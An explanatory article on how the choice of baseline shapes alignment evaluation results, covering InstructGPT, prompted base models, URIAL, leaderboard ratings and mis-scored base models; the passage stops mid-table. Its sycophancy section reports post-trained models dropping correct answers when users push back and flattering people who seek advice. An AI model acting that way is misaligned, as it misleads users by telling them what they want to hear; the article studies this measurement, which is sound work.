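# How the choice of baseline changes what alignment evaluations show

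## What a baseline is and how it changes a result

An alignment evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does what people intend. Most of these evaluations test language models, the programs behind chatbots, and many report a percentage, such as the share of answers that helped, contained a falsehood, or assisted with something dangerous. To judge whether that percentage is good or bad, people need a second number to compare it with, which comes from the baseline. Changing the baseline can turn the same result from a large gain into no gain or a loss.

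Several common baselines are models from earlier stages of building a chatbot. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms. The training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from two or more, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then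 train the assistant to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Developers also train newer assistants on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless. Much alignment evaluation still counts how often a model fails at one of these. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 covers tests of all three. The company sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported that 94.67% of its answers did not assist with the harm. It also sent requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, and counted refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the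 harmful set. To test honesty, it asked factual questions and recorded right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

A baseline is whatever an evaluator compares a system's result with to call it a gain or a loss. An alignment gain is the improvement in intended behaviour that the evaluator credits to alignment training, measured as a difference from a baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control. It has the same role as the untreated group in a drug trial, so a badly chosen baseline spoils the result no matter how carefully the researchers measured the treatment.

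### One score, four headlines

In an invented example, a company tests its new assistant with dangerous requests and finds that it gives harmful answers 4% of the time. On the same requests, the assistant's base model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, the company's previous assistant 5%, a rival company's assistant 2%, and the human staff who now do the job 4%.

If s is the new system's rate and b is the baseline's, the absolute effect is s − b, in percentage points. The relative effect is (s − b) / b, the change as a share of the baseline's rate. The ratio is s / b.

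| Baseline (invented figures) | Baseline's rate | Absolute effect | Relative effect | Ratio | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | −16 points | −80% | 0.2 | "Safety training removes four-fifths of harmful answers" |
| Previous assistant | 5% | −1 point | −20% | 0.8 | "New version gives a fifth fewer harmful answers" |
| Rival's assistant | 2% | +2 points | +100% | 2.0 | "Assistant twice as likely to give harmful answers as its competitor" |
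| Human staff | 4% | 0 points | 0% | 1.0 | "Assistant as safe as trained staff" |

All four headlines are correct, and the assistant behaved in exactly the same way in each row.

The relative effect is the ratio minus one, so the two always agree. But neither shows how common the harm was to begin with. Compared with the previous assistant, the new one prevents 100 harmful answers per 10,000 dangerous requests. If the two rates had been 0.05% and 0.04%, the new assistant would still give a fifth fewer harmful answers, but it would prevent only one per 10,000 requests.

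Relative effects also depend on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. The new assistant gives harmless answers 96% of the time and the rival 98%, so "twice as likely to give harmful answers" can also be reported as "2% fewer harmless answers". The absolute gap is two points either way. Published results can be reported in different ways too. Anthropic described Fable 5.1's harmless rate as almost two percentage points below the 96.34% of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The corresponding harmful rates are 5.33% and 3.66%, so Fable 5.1 gave about 46% more harmful answers. InstructGPT's developers instead reported a relative change in failures, summarising a fall in made-up information from 41% to 21% as "about half as often". Both companies also published the underlying rates, so readers can calculate the other versions.

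Some gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. If the invented company had used 500 requests, its new assistant would have given 20 harmful answers and the old one 25. The standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point gain. The 16-point gap to the base model would still be much too large to attribute to chance. Many evaluators never make this calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

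### Win rates and ratings

Helpfulness has no obvious unit, so evaluators often measure it by preference. They ask a person, or a language model in place of a person, which of two systems' answers to the same request is better. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and the baseline is the system it is compared against. Two equal systems would each win 50% of the time, so a win rate of 50% means no gain over the baseline.

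With many systems, evaluators usually turn wins and losses into a score for each by means of the Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. If system i has score si and system j has score sj, then

P(i beats j) = e^si / (e^si + e^sj)

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose an assistant has a score of 2 and its base model a score of 0. Then e^2 is 7.39, e^0 is 1, and the assistant should win 7.39 / 8.39 of the time, or 88%. Against a rival with a score of 2.5, for which e^2.5 is 12.18, it should win 7.39 / 19.57 of the time, or 38%. A developer can therefore report a triumph or a defeat for the same assistant by choosing whom it plays.

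Lambert explains that developers use the formula in RLHF to train the model that predicts people's preferences. Public leaderboards also use it to rank finished systems. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known leaderboard, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. By January 2024, it had collected about 243,000 conversations with 50 models.

Only the difference between two models' scores affects the predicted win probability. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero and the people who run a leaderboard must pick one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French leaderboard, sets the average rating at 1000 and scales the ratings so that a 400-point gap means tenfold odds of winning, or a 91% win rate. A rating of 1100 on this scale therefore means 100 points above the average of the models that took part. If three models are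 rated 1100, 1000 and 900, and a fourth joins that is 400 points below the weakest, the average falls by 125 points. Re-centring the average at 1000 then raises the leader to 1225, even though it has not improved. The gaps between the original three stay the same, so readers should look at the gaps rather than the individual ratings.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A baseline can also hide an improvement if it scores so close to the top of the scale that a better system has little room to score higher. This is called a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. In the invented example, even a flawless assistant could beat the rival by only two points, but it could beat the base model by 20. If a baseline's rate is zero, the relative effect and the ratio are undefined, since both divide by it.

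Anthropic's child-safety results show a ceiling. Five Claude models scored between 99.90% and 100% on single harmful requests without added instructions, so the test could barely separate them. The same models scored between 84% and 89% in longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually steers towards something harmful. Those scores leave room for improvement, but each has a margin of error of three to six points, so the longer test did not separate the models either. On the refusal test, Fable 5.1 reached the floor by refusing 0% of legitimate requests without added instructions, so no later model can improve on its score.

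In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is among benchmarks in general. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest score anyone has observed. To calculate their saturation index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute e^(−R²). A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which they class as high, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02, which they class as low. They applied the index to 60 widely used text benchmarks, a broad set that leans towards capability, and 29 came out high or very high.

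Saturation is clearly widespread, but "nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on how the standard error is computed. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues computed it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, which increases the estimated size of chance differences. When they varied this choice, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

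### Three tests for any baseline

The model being evaluated and its baseline should differ only in the thing being credited. A company that credits RLHF with a fall in harmful answers needs to use the same model just before RLHF as its baseline. The base model isn't a suitable baseline because it lacks SFT as well as RLHF. The 16-point difference in the invented example therefore reflects post-training as a whole, and RLHF's contribution can't be determined from it.

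The differences can be less visible than a missing training stage. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a paper on transferring safe behaviour between models, ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The benchmarks' official judges scored 49.1% of its responses as safe, but a search for refusal wording found it in only 16.9%. Most of the gap came from incoherent or repetitive text, which is harmless only because it is useless. An assistant that answers coherently and declines dangerous requests gets too little credit against that baseline, because the comparison mixes willingness to help with harm and ability to write coherently.

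*ThinkSafe* (2026) proposes training reasoning models on refusals that they generate themselves. Its main experiments compared this method with rivals trained on different numbers of examples, so a better result might have come from the data alone. To repair the comparison, the researchers retrained one rival, SafePath, on the same set of prompts. The average rate of harmful answers was 4.50% for the new method and 11.50% for SafePath, a gap that the amount of data can't explain.

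**Did each system get equal effort?** A system's score depends on prompts, settings and the number of attempts, and people tend to work harder on their own system than on the baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* asks for at least as much care and computing power on the baseline as on the new method. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that baselines chosen by a different selection procedure from the new method can be weak and so make its benefits misleading. This can happen without any cheating. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that a researcher may choose a setting that suits the new technique without learning whether it suits the old one, and that the least careful experiments tend to produce the most impressive results.

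**Does the comparison match the decision it informs?** In the invented example, a customer choosing between two vendors needs the rival's 2%. The company's engineers need the old version's 5% to decide whether to replace it, and a manager considering handing staff's work to the assistant needs the staff's 4%. If staff will keep doing the work with the assistant's help, the manager instead needs a measure of human–AI synergy, which is how much better a person with AI does than the better of the two alone. The base model row shows the biggest improvement, but hardly anyone needs that comparison except researchers who want to know whether post-training works.

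The conditions of use also have to match. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than Opus 5 (5.33% against 3.66%). On Anthropic's website, where every conversation includes a standing set of instructions, Fable 5.1 gave them less often (0.47% against 1.46%). A programmer building directly on the model and a visitor to the website should therefore draw opposite conclusions about which is safer.

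### Weak baselines elsewhere in machine learning

These problems also occur outside alignment research. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) returned to a standard test for film recommendation systems and carefully set up an old method, matrix factorisation. That method beat every newer one reported on the test over five years, even though the papers reporting the newer methods had followed the field's accepted practices.

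The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from physics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve differential equations describing fluids. These methods are meant to be faster than conventional numerical solvers, which serve as the baseline. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

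McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. The first is that the comparison must hold accuracy or running time equal, because a conventional solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. Without this rule, the same method could appear many times faster just by being run at lower accuracy. The second is that the conventional solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. They then reran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and the conventional solver did better in seven. One reported thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and another became a tenfold slowdown.

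The review covers one area of physics, and its two authors made the judgements themselves, so 79% is not an estimate of the rate in alignment research. The papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements than the papers with weak ones, and that pattern probably applies more widely.

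## The base model, with and without a prompt

In the invented example, the new assistant looked best when compared with its own base model. That kind of comparison usually includes two gains, only one of which requires training. A base model continues text, and a bare request is a poor beginning for the text the user wants. Ouyang and colleagues chose an example in which they asked GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more writing assignments, as if the request had been one item in a teacher's list.

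A prompt can fix much of this. If the request follows a few examples of requests with good answers, another good answer becomes the likeliest continuation, although nothing inside the model has changed. An evaluator can therefore compare an assistant with the raw base model, which receives only the user's request, or with the prompted base model, which receives the same request after some examples or instructions. The full difference is the sum of two parts:

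post-trained − raw = (post-trained − prompted) + (prompted − raw)

The last bracket is a gain from elicitation, the prompts, settings and attempts used to get a model's best performance. Evaluators who report only the left-hand side credit this gain to training too.

### InstructGPT against four versions of GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues reported both comparisons in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors, who judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to raw GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to prompted GPT-3 in 71 ± 4%. Both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

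To choose the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best candidates. The team kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model, which predicts the contractors' preferences. The developers put far more work into InstructGPT, training it on contractors' own answers to about 13,000 requests and then for 256,000 rounds against a reward model. Two hours of work and four candidates are unlikely to have produced the best possible prompt, so a more thorough search might have lowered the 71%.

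Ouyang and colleagues also made two baselines by fine-tuning GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, written as instructions. The last column below gives the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley–Terry model equals the difference between the two systems' scores.

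| InstructGPT's opponent (all 175B) | InstructGPT's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, raw | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.27 |
| GPT-3 with the contest prompt | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 |

Prompting GPT-3 cuts the log-odds of InstructGPT winning from 1.73 to 0.90, so the prompt accounts for 48% of the gap between raw GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Given the margins of error, the share could be anywhere from about 35% to 62%. The share also depends on the scale, and it is 40% if the gap is measured as win rate above 50%, which falls from 35 points to 21.

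The log-odds calculation assumes that each system has a single strength that holds for every request and judge, so that gaps between systems add up. The paper's other results don't fit this assumption well, so "nearly half" is only a rough figure. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with an SFT version of GPT-3, and the T0 model won 26.8% of its comparisons with the same version. If gaps added up, InstructGPT should have beaten the T0 model 88% of the time, but it did so only 79% of the time. For FLAN, the same calculation gives 87%, but the actual figure was 78%.

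InstructGPT still shows a large gain over GPT-3 when GPT-3 is prompted. Even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with or without the prompt.

The FLAN and T0 results show that a trained baseline isn't always a stronger one. In these head-to-head tests, the base model with two hours of prompt writing was a stronger baseline than the models trained on a million examples, though all three scored about the same on a seven-point quality scale. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the head-to-head result partly to a mismatch in tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

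The researchers acknowledged that the test requests probably also favoured InstructGPT, because they came from customers who had been using earlier InstructGPT models and so tended to write plain instructions. When the researchers repeated the test with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, the results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. They left prompted GPT-3 out of the repeat because those customers had already shaped their requests to suit GPT-3. The repeat therefore supports InstructGPT's win over raw GPT-3, but it doesn't check the 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3.

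### When the gain depends on the prompt

Adding a prompt doesn't always help the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues gave both models the openings of sentences, many chosen because they invite abuse, and an automatic scorer rated the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as offensive as possible.

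| Instruction | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B | InstructGPT relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 | +1% |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 | −16% |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 | +40% |

Asking GPT-3 to be respectful did not change how toxic its outputs were. InstructGPT's outputs became less toxic when it was asked to be respectful and more toxic when it was asked to be offensive. Training had made the model more responsive to instructions, and whether that counts as an alignment gain depends on the instruction. The paper's summary, that InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs, applies only when the models are asked to be respectful.

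Truthfulness also varied with the prompt. The researchers tested both models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When each question followed six example questions and answers, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time and InstructGPT 69%. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, GPT-3's score barely changed, at 24%, but InstructGPT's fell to 32%, which removed most of the gap. Much of the fall came from caution, since the share of InstructGPT's answers that were true but uninformative rose from 2% to 30%. A reader who saw only the second pair of scores would conclude that training had done little for truthfulness.

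### Prompting as the baseline to beat

A few months before the InstructGPT paper appeared, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the prompted model as a standard of comparison in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They asked whether simple prompting was a workable baseline for alignment, because training on human feedback is complicated and expensive and they wanted to save it for goals that simpler methods couldn't reach. By that standard, a training method that only matches a good prompt hasn't justified its added expense.

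"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" describes a prompt made of 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words long. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before anyone had built the evaluations. The team then tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on about 200 pairs of answers, where the model had to favour the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models gained more. It helped even on harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous.

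Askell and colleagues changed more than the prompt in some of their comparisons. In the toxicity test, the raw model received only the opening of a sentence. The prompted model received that opening inside a further exchange in which the user asked for a non-toxic ending and the assistant announced a harmless one. The fall in toxicity therefore reflects that request as well as the 14 conversations in the prompt. The tests with human judges didn't include a raw model, because it would probably have broken the dialogue format or failed to stop at the end of its turn. The weakest prompt in those tests had a single example conversation, and the full prompt beat it only 53% of the time with the 52-billion-parameter model and 56% with the 13-billion-parameter one. One conversation may provide most of the prompt's benefit, but confirming that would require a comparison with the raw model.

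Carrying a long prompt has costs, since the model must process it with every request and it takes up space that the user might need. Askell and colleagues proposed a way to move its effect into the model, which they called context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to minimise

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, and p₀ and p_θ are the predictions of the original model and the copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of predictions is from another and is zero when they match. The copy learns to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original makes with it.

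Training directly on the prompt would have a different effect. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model given that prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list would instead make the model assign higher probability to such lists, without making it predict 64 at the start of a new text. The researchers put the 14 conversations in front of a mixture of general text and questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position, with their probabilities, and trained the copies to reproduce those probabilities. On many tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, though human judges preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

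Context distillation gives evaluators a useful baseline for RLHF. A distilled model needs no prompt, so evaluators can give it exactly the same request as the finished assistant, and it will usually answer in the right format. But it has learned nothing from people's preferences beyond what a prompt could convey.

Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompting to be enough. They worried it might only teach a model to imitate people in its training data. Such a model could sound honest and still imply that it was able to book a flight.

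### The argument that alignment is mostly style

Two years later, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) argued that a short prompt could do nearly everything post-training does.

1. **A base model and its post-trained version mostly choose the same words.** Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests. At every token, they checked how the base model ranked the token that the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.
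2. **Where the two differ, the difference is mostly one of manner.** The tokens that the base model ranked low included "Hello", "However", apologies and safety disclaimers. The facts in an answer, such as a dog breed's name and weight, mostly fell where the models agreed.
3. **The differences come early.** They shrink as an answer goes on. Given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can complete a good answer by itself.
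4. **A prompt can therefore supply what is missing.** The base model already has the knowledge and needs only the manner.

URIAL, a prompt written to test the conclusion, contains three example answers in ChatGPT's orderly, friendly style and a description of how a good assistant behaves, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The base model Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the version Meta had trained with RLHF. The weaker Llama-2-7B with URIAL averaged 4.33, below the 4.47 of its fine-tuned version.

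The token counts are weaker evidence than they look because they weight every token equally, though one token can settle an entire answer. When someone asks for help with a crime, whether the answer opens with "Sure" or "I cannot" determines nearly everything that follows. Lin and colleagues also showed the base model the chat model's own words up to each point, so once the chat model had begun a refusal, the base model got credit for continuing it, even if it would never have begun one. In a 200-token answer, a 92.2% match still leaves about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three choices.

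Calling the remainder "style" is also a problem. Lin and colleagues found refusals and safety warnings among the tokens that changed most, and refusal is the behaviour an evaluator tests to find out whether a model is harmless.

On 200 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B with a bare template scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety. Adding three URIAL examples to the prompt raised the score to 4.29, and adding eight raised it to 4.97. The RLHF version scored 5.00. On these requests, at least, the eight-example prompt recovered almost all of the apparent safety gain from RLHF, though both scores are so close to the maximum that they could be hiding a real difference.

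But the prompt was partly a product of alignment training. One of its three examples dealt with a request for ways to torture a friend, and Lin and colleagues adapted its description of a good assistant from the one Meta wrote for Llama-2-chat. They knew what to write because they had seen what post-trained assistants do. The experiment shows that a base model can produce this behaviour without any change to its parameters, which is a weaker claim than saying that post-training adds only style. Lin and colleagues advised against replacing training with URIAL everywhere, and said that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training.

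### Second turns and sampling settings

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a benchmark that URIAL's designers hadn't built. In each MT-Bench conversation, the user asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | Post-trained, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Post-trained, second turn |
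|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

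URIAL won the first turn with only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1. Lin and colleagues had reported their wins with the same two models, so the original result holds but doesn't extend to most of the others. The post-trained models won the second turn every time, and their average lead was 0.8 points in the first turn and 2.0 in the second.

The prompt caused some of the second-turn weakness, because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. Zhao and colleagues kept those examples and added three two-turn ones under a separate label. Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, and Mistral-7B v0.2's from 5.55 to 6.31. This closed a little over half of the gap to the trained model for Llama and a little under half for Mistral. An evaluator who used the original prompt would have credited training with roughly twice the second-turn gain found with the extended prompt.

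They also found that the settings used to generate text mattered as much as the examples. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. A repetition penalty makes a token less likely once it has appeared. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of zero and a penalty of 1.15, which differ from MT-Bench's usual settings. With those values, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so the three examples and the description added only 0.39 points. Much of the gain that had seemed to come from the prompt was therefore available from the base model with suitable settings.

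Mistral evidently picked up from URIAL's three examples how answers relate to questions, as well as how they sound. Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers by one place, so that each followed the wrong question. The style was unchanged, but Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, well below the 6.52 it got in the same experiment with no examples.

Refining the prompt narrowed the first-turn gap further. The benefit of adding random high-quality examples levelled off after 10 to 30. Choosing examples by their effect on the MT-Bench score worked better and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the post-trained version. The 7.81 probably overstates how well the prompt works, because the researchers chose the examples using the same questions on which they reported the score.

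The fairest comparison in the paper gives prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. With up to about 50 examples, the two methods gave Mistral nearly identical first-turn scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead at between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. In the second turn, fine-tuning scored higher with both models even though every example had only one turn, so it had taught them something more general than the pattern in the examples. Adding more examples to the prompt lowered second-turn scores until the prompted model did worse than the base model without a prompt.

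A prompted baseline can therefore hide real gains if the test covers only what the prompt demonstrates. Single-question tests don't show that a prompted model handles follow-up messages poorly. A test at one well-chosen temperature doesn't show that a base model can deteriorate badly at others, while a post-trained model does about equally well at all of them. An evaluator who wants to know what post-training adds for users should vary the settings and the length of the conversation, and give the base model a prompt suited to each. Zhao and colleagues tested only how well models follow instructions, so their results don't show how far a prompt can replace safety training.

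### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Recent comparisons with base models have focused on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The base model is an awkward baseline for measuring it because post-training changes several things at once.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two of them. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) in five model families. Each question appeared once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". From the probabilities of the answer letters, they calculated

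lead = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a suggestion pushes a base model and its post-trained version equally, by 2. If the original answer's lead was 1 in the base model and 4 in the post-trained model, only the base model switches.

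The real models behaved much like this. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, usually with little change in accuracy. The released models therefore switched less often than their base models, but the suggestions didn't push them any less. An evaluator who counted switches would report that post-training had reduced sycophancy, when it had mainly made the models firmer about all their answers, right or wrong.

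In conversation, by contrast, every post-trained checkpoint gave up more correct answers when challenged than its base model did at equal certainty. After a model had answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral gave up at most about 20% of their correct answers at any level of certainty, while the released models gave up over half of those they held with low certainty. The chat format doesn't explain the difference, because adding the markers that separate a user's turn from an assistant's didn't create the behaviour in the base models, and leaving them out didn't remove it from the post-trained ones.

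*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also found that the direction of the change depends on the test. The study followed three openly documented models from base to final version.

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
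| Perez | Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Flattering or indulging someone who asks for advice | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

Post-training appears to improve results on the first test and make them clearly worse on the other two. The base models had to be handled differently to make the comparison possible. For ELEPHANT, Yang and colleagues gave them a plain question-and-answer prompt and counted only their coherent replies.

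The SycEval row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' results. The base version of Llama-3.1, from which Tülu 3 was trained, dropped 59% of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' study but at most about 20% in Yao and colleagues', most likely because the studies applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues used open-ended mathematical and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to one with a citation. Yao and colleagues' "Are you sure?" message gave no reason and no alternative answer. When they instead replied with "I think the answer is" and a specific letter, the same base model switched about half the time. Base models seem to change their answers when an objection includes a reason or a specific alternative, while post-trained models often change theirs in response to the objection alone.

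These results also matter for using the base model as a safety limit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) presents a mathematical account in which preference training increases sycophancy if flattering answers are over-represented among the base model's highest-rated ones. It proposes constraining RLHF so that sycophancy can't rise above the base model's level. That limit would be strict when the user only asks "Are you sure?", but on the Perez opinion test it would still let a model side with the user about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model.

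## Base models scored below their ability

A comparison with the right baseline can still mislead if the evaluator measures the baseline badly. The best-documented cases involve gains in capability, not alignment. They come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that reached a right answer more likely. A right answer gets no reward if the program can't find it, so the model also learns to put its answers where the program can find them. The base model hasn't had this training, and an evaluator can easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for better reasoning.

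*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the base model scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official figures or a standardised re-test. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores, and in several cases the trained model scored below the properly measured base model. The likely causes included poor answer parsing, unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and prompts without examples.

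One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics even when it was rewarded at random. The paper gave the model's score before training as about 49% on the MATH-500 benchmark, but the standardised re-test gave 64.3%. The last column below uses the re-test score as the starting score and keeps the trained models' scores unchanged.

| What training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
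|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Answer format alone | 16.4 | about 1 |

A commenter on the essay objected to this kind of calculation because nobody had re-scored the trained models under the better setup, which might have raised every score by 15 points and left the gains intact. The essay's authors agreed that re-scoring everything would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers hadn't released the trained models. They mainly argued that if better settings alone raise a base model's accuracy, a similar rise after training is poor evidence of better reasoning. The commenter concluded, rightly it seems, that the papers hadn't provided enough evidence for their claims, which is a milder conclusion than the essay had first suggested.

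The standardised re-test partly answers the objection, because it also scored some trained models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports MATH-500 scores between 76.5% and 79.4% for three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gains of 12 to 15 points therefore remain when the base model is tested with the same care. Those teams didn't use random rewards, so the re-test doesn't show whether gains from such rewards would also remain. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many surprising results of this kind appear only where the base model can already solve the task within several attempts, while ordinary rewards also work on harder tasks.

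### Answer format and parsing

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) avoided the objection by scoring the same stored outputs twice. Lyu tested whether models trained on mathematics really improve at multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Evaluators usually score such tests with an answer extractor, a program that finds the chosen answer in the model's text.

One question was about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained with RLVR put the letter B in a box, using a formatting command common in mathematical writing. Both answers were right, but an extractor marked the base model wrong because it read only boxed answers.

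Lyu therefore wrote a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models. The part of the gain due to format is then

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor

On 500 questions from the science test ARC-Challenge, the measured gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractors and 9.8 with the fixed extractor. The difference of 20.8 points was the format gain, which made up 68% of the gain measured with the box-only extractors. Other public extractors gave different results on the same text.

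| Where the extractor looks | Gain from RLVR (points) |
|---|---|
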